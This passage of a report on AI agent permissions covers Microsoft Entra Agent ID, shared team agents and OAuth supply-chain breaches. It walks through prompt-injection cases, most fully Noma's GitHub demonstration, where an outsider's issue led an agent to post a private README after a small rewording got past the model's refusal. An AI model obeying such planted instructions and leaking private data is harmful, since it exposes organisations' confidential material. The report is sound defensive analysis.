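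For example, the developer marks Microsoft Graph, the API for data in Microsoft 365, as inheritable. The administrator then grants the blueprint principal permission to read user profiles. All five assistants can now read profiles, and so can a sixth that the company creates next year. When Entra issues a token for an assistant, it combines the inherited permissions with any the administrator granted directly to that assistant.

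This saves work in the same way as Anthropic and Okta's central approval, and has a similar drawback. Suppose only the startup team's assistant needs to create tasks for staff. An administrator can grant the permission to that assistant alone, but granting it to the blueprint principal is just as quick and avoids another request when a second team wants the feature. If the administrator does that, the other four assistants also get the permission, though nobody requested it for them.

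Microsoft's documentation is less clear about how finely a company can control inheritance. Its guide for administrators recommends starting with a list of individual scopes, but its page on inheritance describes only two options, inheriting all of a service's permissions or none. Semperis, an identity security company, found the option to list individual scopes in the documentation for the beta version of Graph. Under the "all" setting, every agent automatically inherits any permission that an administrator later grants to the blueprint principal for that service.

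For highly privileged agents, Microsoft recommends leaving the permissions out of the inheritable list, so that each installation needs a new decision. It also advises companies to audit which inherited permissions their agents use and remove the rest.

That audit is harder than it sounds because inherited permissions don't show on the agent identity. Compass noticed this in its tests, and Microsoft confirms that neither its administration site nor Graph lists them there. According to IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio*, the security company Proofpoint found the same. A manager reviewing the North American assistant might approve its access after seeing only one role on one storage account, although the assistant can also read every employee's profile. To find the inherited permissions, the reviewer has to check both the blueprint's settings and the grants to its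 principal, or inspect a token.

Microsoft seems to be fixing this. Semperis found new fields for inherited permissions in the beta version of Graph, but not in the stable version. An auditing program that uses the stable version can therefore still miss inherited permissions.

### What Microsoft blocks, and what it allows

Microsoft enforces some least-privilege limits itself. Administrators can't make an agent a Global Administrator, who controls the whole tenant, or a User Administrator. They also can't consent to some Graph permissions for an agent, including User.ReadWrite.All, which gives full control of every user's account.

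Microsoft's stated reason is that many powerful functions in Entra "assume a human administrator with careful intent". This is the third assumption behind SaaS permissions, that human judgement keeps people from using all the access they hold, and Microsoft is right to drop it for agents. A human Global Administrator may be able to delete every account in a company, but would seldom do so because of an instruction in an email.

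The limits are looser than Microsoft's summary suggests, though. On the same page, Microsoft says administrators can assign agents "only lower privileged roles (such as a reader role)", then lists 84 permitted roles, about two-thirds of which have "Administrator" in their names. Exchange Administrator manages the company's email system, and SharePoint Administrator manages its shared sites and files. Both roles have less power than Global Administrator but far more than a reader role.

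Semperis found a similar gap with agents' user accounts. According to Microsoft's documentation, these accounts cannot be assigned privileged administrator roles, but Semperis could assign them 3 of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged. It could also assign several powerful roles that Microsoft doesn't mark as privileged, including Exchange, SharePoint and Billing Administrator.

One of the three privileged roles was AI Administrator, which is also on Microsoft's permitted list. Compass found that someone with this role could make every blueprint change it tested, including adding credentials. An agent with the role could presumably take over other agents, unless Microsoft has a separate check to prevent this.

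In its broadest test, published in June 2026, Compass tried to assign 1,041 API permissions across 79 resources (the services and APIs that the permissions apply to). Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Many permissions are harmless, so the proportion allowed is a poor measure of risk by itself. More worryingly, Compass classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous.

Some of the six gave much the same power as permissions on the blocked list, which made the list a weak defence. For example, Entra blocks Application.ReadWrite.All but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which can also add credentials to other programs. Another allowed permission let an agent assign directory roles to others, including Global Administrator, a role the agent could never hold itself.

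Compass saw no limits on the roles an agent could be given in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An agent could even become an Owner, with full control over the resources the role covers. Microsoft advises assigning Azure roles on specific resources, such as the single storage account in the sales example. That would keep the assistant's access narrow, but only if the administrator follows the advice.

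Microsoft has changed at least one entry in its published list since these tests, adding the Security Reader role, which Compass reported it could already give to agents. This corrects the documentation without tightening the limits. Exchange, SharePoint and Windows 365 Administrator are still permitted. Compass did its research in about two weeks on a product that was changing quickly, and Microsoft says its lists will evolve, so the exact counts may already be out of date.

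### How a reader becomes a writer

A narrow role also tends to gain permissions over time. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than intended, and nobody revisits it.

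The same could easily happen to the sales assistant. In January it reads price lists and reports errors. In March the team asks it to correct them, and an administrator gives it write access to the whole storage account, which also holds signed contracts. By June the team has moved the price lists elsewhere. The assistant no longer needs access to the account but can still overwrite the contracts. Each decision had a sensible reason, and a yearly review might not happen until the following January.

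Microsoft's first remedy is to build roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than teams or job titles. The sales assistant would have one role for reading price lists and another for correcting them, and neither would give it access to the contracts. Microsoft also recommends separating reading from writing when an agent does both, and requiring approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data.

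Entra makes this harder because administrators can't assign custom Entra roles to agents. They have to choose from the built-in roles, which Microsoft designed mostly for people's jobs. Microsoft acknowledges that there may be no suitable role and suggests Graph permissions as an alternative, but these can be coarse too. Azure is more flexible, since administrators can write their own roles and limit them to particular resources.

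The second remedy is temporary elevation. The agent keeps the same identity and normally holds only a minimal role, but it receives a stronger one for a particular task. For the sales assistant, this could work as follows.

- **Monday, 09:00.** The assistant can read price lists but can't change them.
- **09:05.** It finds three errors and asks for the correcting role. The sales manager approves the request for 30 minutes.
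- **09:10.** It corrects the three prices.
- **09:35.** The role expires, whether or not the assistant has finished.

If this happened every week, the assistant would have write access for 26 hours a year instead of 8,760. That greatly limits what a thief with stolen credentials could do for most of the year. It helps much less against prompt injection, because the assistant may read a hidden instruction during the same half hour it can write. The role also isn't limited to the three errors, so until 09:35 the assistant can change any price on any list the role covers.

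A manager who approves the same request every Monday may stop reading it, as users may with the prompts in Claude. If the agent's software grants the role automatically, nobody checks the request, and anyone who can start the job can trigger the elevation. Microsoft also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

Entra already supports one kind of time limit through access packages, bundles of permissions that an agent, its sponsor or an administrator can request or assign. According to Semperis, the administrator sets who must approve a package and how long it lasts, and a sponsor can ask for an extension. This is clearly better than a standing permission, although a 90-day package will usually last longer than the task it was needed for.

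The third remedy is a tool allowlist, a fixed list of approved actions. The sales assistant might have one tool for reading a price list and another for proposing a correction, but none for deleting a file. An allowlist restricts the agent more than an instruction in its prompt does. Microsoft warns against relying on promises that an agent "will only do X".

The allowlist limits the agent only when it uses those tools. If the agent can also run its own code with the same access token, it may be able to call the storage service directly. Both the role and the allowlist therefore have to be narrow, and Microsoft says every service should check the agent's role again on each call instead of trusting the software that sent the request.

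### What Agent ID still assumes

Agent ID drops the second and third SaaS assumptions, about predictable code and human judgement, only for the most dangerous permissions. For other permissions, an administrator can give an agent much the same access as an ordinary program. Agent ID mostly keeps the first assumption, that a company can know in advance what access is needed. A developer lists the required permissions in the blueprint, and an administrator assigns roles before anyone knows what the agent will be asked to do on a given day.

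Microsoft lets an agent request permissions later, which works better when its job changes. But a permission requested this way can apply to every agent under a blueprint without having been in the list administrators first saw. When administrators give the original approval, they therefore know less about which permissions the agents may end up with.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, a feature that would move further from this assumption. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) introduced it as part of a larger set of security products. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), an agent would get only the authority needed for an approved task, and only for as long as the task took. It could never get authority that its user lacked, and actions with larger consequences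 could require a person's approval.

A related feature would reduce an agent's access when its behaviour looked risky. In Help Net Security's example, an agent that processes expenses reads a suspicious instruction and attempts something unrelated. The system could then remove the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. This could limit the damage without stopping the agent's work, if the system detects the problem before the agent approves a payment.

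The November preview does considerably less. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, found that it had pages for detecting and correcting excessive permissions, but that it didn't support many types of resource and returned "Unable to check" for some applications. Bradley, an independent specialist in Microsoft's identity products, expects almost nobody to use it in this form. Bradley's account is a first look from the opening day of a Microsoft conference, so it is a better guide to the preview than to the finished product.

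Most of the system also still relies on the sixth assumption, that access needs change slowly enough for periodic review. Access packages can expire, but an ordinary role or an inherited permission stays until someone removes it. Microsoft is working on this too. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* reports a public preview that automates setting up, adjusting and removing agent identities.

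In its guidance, Microsoft rejects the fourth assumption, that a company can review each connection alone, and recommends analysing all of an agent's permissions together. The November preview partly supports this with rules that name two roles an agent must not hold at once, such as creating invoices and approving payments. But each rule applies to a single resource, so it can't prevent risky combinations across applications.

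## Agents with more access than the people who instruct them: shared workplace agents and GitHub Agentic Workflows

Suppose the sales assistant from the Entra example answers questions from everyone on its team. Its account can open the commission plan, which most of the team can't. A salesperson without access who asks about the plan may still get an answer. The assistant is then a confused deputy, using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy, a programmer who in 1988 described a compiler that overwrote a computer company's billing records. A user with no right to change those records had told the compiler to write its output to the billing file.

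Shared workplace agents are exposed mainly to employees asking innocent questions, while agents that read public messages are exposed mainly to strangers giving hostile instructions.

### A new employee asks the team's agent

Companies often give a whole team one agent, which reaches their applications through a service account or the credentials of whoever built it. An article that the security company Wing contributed to The Hacker News gives a hypothetical example. A company with about 1,000 employees gives its marketing team an agent that analyses customer behaviour in Databricks, a data platform. The agent has broad access because it serves people in several roles. John, a new employee whose access is deliberately limited, asks it to analyse churn, the loss of customers. The answer includes detailed records of particular customers that John could not have opened himself.

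With a service account, the request would run roughly like this.

1. John types the question into a chat window. The chat application knows who John is.
2. The agent's program sends a query to Databricks with the service account's token.
3. Databricks checks whether the service account may read the customer records. It may.
4. Databricks returns the records and logs a query by the service account.
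5. The agent writes its answer and shows it to John.

Nobody checks John's permissions at any step. Databricks would have refused the same query from John directly, but it never learns that John asked.

The log has the same gap because it names the agent's account rather than the person who made the request. To find out who saw the customer records, an investigator has to match the time of the query against the chat history, if the company kept it. That could work when few people are using the agent, but it is much harder when ten people are using it at once and each question leads to several queries. Monitoring is also less effective, because reading 5,000 records might raise an alarm for a new employee but would look normal for the marketing agent.

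According to Wing's article, nothing in the example was misconfigured. That is too lenient, since an agent that a junior employee can instruct probably shouldn't have access meant for senior staff. But a review could easily miss the problem, because the agent's access suits its job and John's access suits his. John can get the records because he has permission to talk to the agent, which a company is unlikely to list as a form of access to customer data.

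SaaS had a milder version of this. Some reporting tools let an author share a dashboard that uses the author's own access, so colleagues can see figures from a database they can't open. But they see only the figures the author chose, whereas they can ask a shared agent anything. A human analyst with the same access would also take questions, but might wonder whether a new colleague should have the customer list. The third SaaS assumption, about human judgement, therefore no longer holds for anyone who uses the shared agent.

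The fifth assumption, that authority passes once from a user to a program, doesn't hold either, because John passes no authority to the agent. One fix is for John to give the agent delegated access, so that it queries Databricks with a token that names them both. Databricks would then refuse the query, and its log would show who had asked. But the company may want John to have a churn rate calculated from records that he can't read individually. Delegated access rules that out, unless somebody prepares a summary that he may open.

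An Entra agent with its own user account could behave like Wing's hypothetical agent. If one salesperson shares a folder with it, a colleague who can't open the folder could learn what's in it by asking the agent in Teams, unless the developer has added a check on who is asking.

### When everyone in the channel can read the answer

Checking whether the person asking has access is enough only if nobody else sees the answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a hypothetical scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent retrieves the budget along with executive salary schedules, and the whole channel learns what the chief executive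 earns. The result could have been the same if the chief financial officer had asked, because the agent would still have answered in front of everyone.

Kolhe proposes that the agent use only information that every member of the audience may see. The software determines which information qualifies before the agent retrieves anything. Suppose a channel has three members, Maya, Tom and Priya, and Leo joins later.

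| Document | Maya | Tom | Priya | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Churn summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Budget | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Logo files | No | No | No | Yes |

Before Leo joins, the agent may use only the documents that Maya, Tom and Priya can all open. Maya can open four and the other two can open three each, but they share only the campaign plan and the churn summary. If Maya asks which customers are leaving, the agent gets a credential for those two documents and answers from the churn summary. It never receives the customer records, so it can't name customers from them. This is safer than data loss prevention, in which the agent reads sensitive material and a program then scans its answer for it. A scanner might miss a salary that the model had rounded or described in words.

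When Leo joins, the intersection shrinks to the campaign plan. When Maya asks the same question the next morning, she learns nothing about churn, although three of the four people in the channel are allowed to open the summary. Leo's logo files are also unavailable, because the other three can't open them.

Recalculating the intersection doesn't affect what the agent has already posted. If Leo can scroll back to the previous day, he can read the answer that drew on the churn summary. The agent may also still have that answer in its working memory and repeat it. A company would have to limit what new members can read and clear the agent's memory, as well as change the agent's access.

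The larger drawback is that the agent can draw on less information as the audience grows, since a new member can shrink the set of documents everyone can open but never enlarge it. If each person could open 90% of the documents, and one person's access had no bearing on another's, three people would share about 73% of them, ten people 35% and thirty people 4%. Real teams would share more because colleagues tend to have the same roles. Even so, one contractor in a large channel could make the agent nearly useless there, and an administrator might be tempted to solve that by giving the contractor more access. In many cases, it would be better for the agent to reply privately to the person who asked, using only that person's permissions.

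The calculation also depends on accurate permissions. If Tom still has access to customer records from an old job, the software will treat that access as legitimate. Kolhe's design therefore includes continuous access review, alongside a system that calculates the intersection and another that issues the credentials.

Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, and the version of the article on Okta's site names an Okta or Auth0 product for each of these parts. The proposal's logic is sound despite this commercial interest, but the article doesn't discuss how much less useful the proposal would make the agent.

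Its evidence is also weaker than it looks. Kolhe cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, and argues that in each case the system checked who could retrieve data but not who would receive it. Outside attackers could exploit all four, and none involved colleagues sharing a channel. In the Microsoft case, hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot put a user's data into a web address that sent it to the attacker. Copilot was working for one user, so the intersection of permissions would have been everything that user could open. The remedy would have helped only if the system had also treated the web address as part of the audience. ServiceNow's flaw was instead a failure to verify who was asking, which let an attacker who knew an employee's email address pose as that employee and use agents with the employee's full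 privileges.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. In a public repository, outsiders can usually open an issue, a message that reports a bug or asks for something. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team write plain-language instructions for an AI agent, which then runs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. GitHub first released it in February 2026 and announced a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that it has since become generally available.

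GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before the demonstration described below, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse legitimate channels. GitHub's design separates reading from writing.

1. The agent runs in an isolated container with restricted internet access. It can read from GitHub but doesn't hold the keys for the language model or for its MCP tools.
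2. When the agent wants to change something, such as adding a comment, it places the proposed change in a queue.
3. After the agent has finished, other programs check the queue. They allow only the kinds of change the workflow's author has listed, and only up to a set number, such as three pull requests (proposed changes to the code). They also strip out secrets and unwanted links.
4. A separate job with its own write permission applies whatever passes.

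In July 2026, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed that an agent in this system could still publish private material. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that ran whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

In a public repository, Noma opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but contained instructions for the agent. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched README files, which introduce a project, from one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. The attacker needed no access to the private repository and no stolen password.

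The agent's model had refused the instruction when Noma gave it on its own. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model complied after a small change of wording made the request look like part of its existing task. A model's refusal is less reliable than a block on a tool because it can depend on a single word.

This was a demonstration on Noma's own repositories, not a breach, and it disclosed one README file. It shows that the combination of permissions can fail, but not how many organisations run a similar workflow.

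### Three permissions that each pass review

The agent needed three kinds of access for the leak to happen, and a team could have a good reason for each.

| Permission | Why a team might grant it | Why it looks safe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues in a public repository | The agent has to know what users are asking | The issues are already public |
| Read private repositories | The cause of a bug may be in private code | Reading doesn't publish or change anything |
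| Post a public comment | Users expect a reply | The agent can't alter code |

A reviewer would find little to object to in any single row of the table, but together the three rows let an outsider's text direct the agent to private files and give it a place to publish them. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to get the data out the "lethal trifecta". He was writing in 2025 about an attack through GitHub's official MCP server that also began with a malicious issue in a public repository, so the pattern was well known before Noma's test.

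The fourth SaaS assumption is that a company can review each connection separately. Conventional automation with the same three permissions would be less dangerous, because its fixed code wouldn't treat the text of a GitHub issue as a request to fetch a private file.

If the firm with 12 connectors from the Claude example reviewed every combination, it would have 66 pairs and 220 groups of three to consider. A shorter method is to mark each connector by whether it gives access to private data, brings in text from outsiders, or can send data out. The company then looks closely at any agent whose connectors together have all three marks. Even an agent with one connector may need this review, because a mailbox, for example, contains private correspondence, receives messages from strangers and can send mail anywhere.

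Removing one of the three is the surest protection. If Noma's agent had been unable to read private repositories, its comment could have revealed only public information. A team could also split the work between two agents, one that talks to the public and one that reads private code. This helps only if the agents don't pass text freely to each other. Otherwise, the public-facing agent could pass along an outsider's instructions, and the other could send back private files.

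### Whose mistake it was

Noma called the problem a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights described the workflow as misconfigured and over-permissioned. Both descriptions are partly right. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow needs a personal access token to read other repositories. A GitHub user creates this credential, and the workflow's author has to add it deliberately. The author of a workflow like Noma's therefore lets anyone who can get the agent to read an issue make use of the token's access.

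On the other hand, GitHub's product is meant for agents that read untrusted text, so a workflow author might reasonably have expected its safeguards to cover this case. GitHub does warn in its architecture documentation that the layer for staging and checking writes doesn't protect against permissions that someone allocated badly at the start. But a team would have to work out for itself that this applies to an issue-answering agent with a broad token.

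Noma told GitHub about the problem first, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that Noma published with GitHub's knowledge. Noma also suggested that GitHub add a warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had neither added the warning nor answered questions from The Register, a technology news site.

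### What separating and checking can achieve

GitHub's separation of reading from writing limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. If the workflow's author has allowed only one comment, the agent can't rewrite code or open hundreds of issues. The separation does much less to prevent disclosure, because the one permitted comment can contain anything the agent has read. An agent that can read private repositories but not write to them can still leak their contents through a public one.

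Workflow authors can also weaken the separation by giving the agent direct write permission or adding custom jobs. GitHub's FAQ says that these don't inherit all the checks on the queue. When the product became generally available, InfoQ likewise noted that its protections depend on how each team configures its workflows.

The checks on outgoing data are good at finding and removing text with a distinctive format, such as an API key, but a private README or product plan looks like any other text that an agent might put in a comment. GitHub can also run a threat detection step that checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything is written, but this also relies on what the text looks like. A team can require a person to approve the comment, which would help if the reviewer recognised the material as private.

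Another approach is to control what the agent reads from outsiders. Noma's advice includes never treating user-controlled content as trusted instructions, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). In a comment quoted there, a reader explains why this is difficult. Programmers dealt with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by separating instructions from data, but people write to an agent because they want it to do something, so an issue that asks for help is both data and a request.

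GitHub's filter avoids that difficulty by checking who wrote the text instead of analyzing its content. In public repositories, according to GitHub's documentation, the agent by default sees only content that owners, members and collaborators have written or approved. This default should make a workflow much harder for a stranger to hijack. But a workflow that sorts bug reports from the public can't use it, and GitHub tells developers to set the filter's threshold to "none" in such cases, so the agents most exposed to strangers get the least protection from the filter. The filter also doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account.

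Filtering input also doesn't prevent leaks that happen without an attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents' access to internal work and ability to post to public repositories were enough to cause it. A program that looks for keys and links in text would also be unlikely to recognise a confidential screenshot.

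A more direct solution is to track where information came from. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes how this works with secrecy labels. Each piece of data has a set of tags naming the private repositories it came from, and the agent has its own set. The agent may read data only if its set includes all the data's tags, and it may write to a place only if that place's set includes all the agent's tags.

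If a private file has the tag *web-app* and a public issue has no tags, an agent with the *web-app* tag can read the file but can't comment on the issue, because the issue lacks that tag. An agent with no tags can comment on the issue but can't read the file. Neither agent can do what Noma's did, however the attacker words the request. The rule would also apply to a screenshot posted by mistake.

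The rule is audience-based permission for an audience that includes everyone. A public issue is like a channel that anybody can join, so the intersection of its readers' permissions covers only public material. The rule also has the same drawback. An agent that had read the private code couldn't tell a customer that a fix would be ready on Friday unless somebody approved an exception, even if the team was happy for customers to know.

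GitHub's system can already attach these labels. But GitHub Next says in that undated post that the system only tracks secrecy and doesn't yet enforce it, so the input filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". In March, GitHub had promised to introduce, in the coming months, controls based on whether a repository is public or private.

A cruder version is available as a setting. If a workflow replies in public, its author can limit the agent to public repositories, even if its token can reach private ones. If the author sets only the level of trust for incoming content and omits the list of repositories, the policy covers every repository the token can access, according to GitHub's documentation.

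## Access an employee granted to an AI product: the Vercel and Context.ai breach

Unlike Noma, which had to persuade an agent to misuse its access, the attacker in a breach disclosed in April 2026 used an AI product's access without involving its agents. The victim was Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. A Vercel employee had connected a work Google account to a product from Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents. The attacker stole the resulting OAuth token from Context.ai, used it to take over the employee's account, and then read credentials that customers had stored with Vercel.

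The attacker used valid OAuth permissions and didn't need a flaw in Vercel's platform, according to Field Effect's *Vercel confirms supply-chain breach linked to third-party AI tool* (2026). The token gave the attacker the access that the employee had granted to Context.ai. No agent followed a hidden instruction or chose the wrong tool.

### From sign-up to breach

The product was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai sold to consumers, who signed up on their own. Users worked with agents on presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and one feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Most of this sequence comes from that bulletin and Vercel's own (2026), which describes what the attacker did next.

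- **June 2025.** Context.ai launches AI Office Suite. The Vercel employee signs up at some point afterwards, on a date that neither company gives.
- **March 2026.** An intruder gets into Context.ai's servers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and probably copies the OAuth tokens of some users. Context.ai notices the intrusion, hires the security firm CrowdStrike, informs one customer and shuts the product down. It doesn't yet know that the intruder has taken tokens.
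- **March to April.** The attacker takes over the employee's Google account, gets from there into the employee's Vercel account, and then moves through Vercel's internal systems.
- **19 April.** Vercel discloses the breach. Context.ai, using information from Vercel, says that a stolen token appears to have been the way in.
- **16 October.** Vercel closes the incident.

Published accounts differ on when and how the breach began. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated it to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months, and then corrected this to February 2026. The February date comes from Hudson Rock, a security firm that found evidence of password-stealing malware on the computer of a Context.ai employee who had apparently been looking for ways to cheat at the game Roblox. According to The Hacker News (2026), Hudson Rock raised the infection only as a possible cause.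 Trend Micro lists it as confirmed, although Context.ai's own account begins in March and doesn't mention malware. The security firm OX Security starts with the Vercel employee installing Context.ai's browser extension. Both accounts could be right, since the malware would explain how the attacker got into Context.ai, and the extension would explain how the token came to exist.

Nobody has published how the attacker got from the Google account into Vercel's systems, though the route affects which remedies would have worked. Trend Micro suggests that the employee may have signed in to Vercel through Google, that the attacker may have found credentials in the employee's email or files, or that the attacker may have gone through another connected tool.

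### Why the usual controls didn't stop it

Multi-factor sign-in requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when an employee signs in. An OAuth token is issued after sign-in, and Google doesn't require a password or code from the program that presents it, so the thief needed neither. Such tokens often keep working even after the password is changed. Vercel sensibly advises its customers to turn on multi-factor sign-in, but that wouldn't have blocked this token.

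A Google Workspace administrator can restrict which outside programs employees may connect. Context.ai says that Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" the employee to grant such broad permissions. Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss the settings. Context.ai has an interest in shifting some of the blame, but the employee did grant the permissions, so any restrictions Vercel had must not have prevented it.

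Scopes could have limited what the token allowed, but the employee accepted all of them. Neither bulletin lists the scopes. The employee wanted help with a document and had little reason to think about what a thief could do with the same access. The grant covered only that employee's account, but that account led to a Vercel account, which led to customers' credentials. An administrator reviewing only this connection, as the fourth SaaS assumption allows, would have seen a request for one person's data.

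Expiry was probably little help either, because a refresh token can keep a grant going for months. Neither company says whether the attacker took a refresh token, but a product whose agents work in a user's applications over weeks would normally need them, and the supplier has to store them. Renewing access usually also requires the program's own secret, but an intruder in the supplier's servers is well placed to find it.

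The product launched in June 2025, so the grant was at most about nine months old when the intruder reached Context.ai's servers. A company that reviewed access every quarter would have had two or three chances to find it. But managers who review access usually look at the roles their staff hold, and purchasing departments look at the suppliers they pay, so an employee's free sign-up would not have appeared in either check.

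The breach is most relevant to the second assumption, about predictable code, which fails whenever a token is stolen. The theft is harder to notice with an AI product, because an agent may open unfamiliar files at odd hours as part of its normal work, while the same requests from a calendar program would look strange.

### What the attacker could read

Vercel stores its customers' environment variables, which are settings that their applications read when they run. These range from harmless values, such as the name of a region, to database passwords and API keys. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables.

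A customer could mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could read its value back. Vercel has found no evidence that the attacker got any of these values. The attacker listed and decrypted unmarked variables for what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers. Vercel later searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional accounts.

SANS, a security training organisation, quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that Vercel stores all customers' variables "fully encrypted at rest", and Vercel's bulletin also describes the attacker decrypting them. Trend Micro, however, says that Vercel didn't encrypt the unmarked variables in storage, and cites Rauch for the claim. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk, but does little against an intruder using an account that is allowed to see the decrypted values, which is why the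 "sensitive" setting made such a difference.

That setting was off by default, so it protected only the customers who had turned it on. Vercel announced on 20 April that new variables would be sensitive by default.

The stolen credentials could keep working after the breach ended, just as the original token had kept working after the employee signed up. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, wasn't enough, because a copied database password would work until someone changed it. One customer publicly reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, OpenAI had warned them about a leaked API key, and that the key had existed only in Vercel. This single report doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

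Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply chain attack, from Context.ai to Vercel and from Vercel to its customers. Those customers had no relationship with Context.ai and no way to see that Vercel was connected to it. The fifth SaaS assumption, that authority passes once from a user to one program, doesn't account for the risk to them.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

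Eight months earlier, attackers had done much the same thing on a larger scale. Drift is a website chatbot owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that the attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

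The attackers first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then exported records in bulk and searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. As in the Vercel breach, the first credentials were useful mainly for finding more credentials.

The thefts from the two suppliers also looked similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, investigators found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attackers then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens.

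On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token for Salesforce, including the refresh tokens. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) notes that in its alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A company without a list of its Drift connections would have had to compile one during the incident.

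Unlike the Vercel breach, the Drift breach involved a product that customers had adopted as companies and that had a settings page for administrators. Most of the stolen tokens probably came from connections that somebody in authority had approved.

### What an AI product adds

Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, sees the same pattern in both incidents, with different suppliers. He told The Hacker News that none of it "required a novel AI attack technique". Blasco argues that AI agents make an old weakness worse, because their suppliers hold many broad grants and are often young companies without mature security. Nudge Security has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells SaaS security software, but Blasco is plainly right that the weakness is old. A conventional program for backing up documents could have held a similar token, and a thief could have used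 it in the same way.

The second half is strongest on the breadth of access. The developer of a product that promises to make a presentation from any material the user has can't know whether that material is in a file, an email or a sales database. The developer therefore has a reason to ask for access to everything at the start, and if the user refuses, some of the product won't work. The first SaaS assumption, that the necessary access is known in advance, fails here.

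When an agent acts in several applications, its supplier also holds several tokens for each user. If 300 people each connect four applications, an intruder who reaches the server storing the tokens may find 1,200 of them. Vercel says Context.ai's compromised Google app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

Sign-ups outside the IT department are an older problem. CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security* reports that Varonis, a data security company, found an average of 1,200 unofficial applications per company, and 52% of employees using high-risk OAuth applications. Those figures cover all kinds of applications. AI products may well have increased the number, because they are new, useful and easy to try, but neither the Vercel case nor the Varonis figures show by how much.

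### Access that outlasts the task

Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees outside IT about how their organisations control AI. The respondents were in eight countries, and all worked at organisations that used AI and had at least 500 employees. Delinea sells security software that authorises access at the moment of use, and it recommends this approach in response to its findings.

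The most relevant finding here is that 42% of IT and security leaders have no automatic removal of access after a session. The other 58% are not necessarily safe, because their automatic controls don't always cover every agent or tool, according to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026). The article also uses the 42% figure for a slightly different claim, that many agent credentials remain active until an audit.

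An ordinary OAuth grant stays in place after an employee closes the browser or logs out of the AI product. If the Vercel employee tried AI Office Suite for one afternoon in the autumn and never returned, removing access after that session would have left Context.ai with no usable token for the employee's account to lose in March. It would have helped much less if the employee was still using the product every week.

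According to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?*, 48% of the employees said they always or regularly used AI to reach company data without formal approval. Among the IT leaders, 34% said the most recent AI access had come through an unsupervised business team or an employee acting without formal approval.
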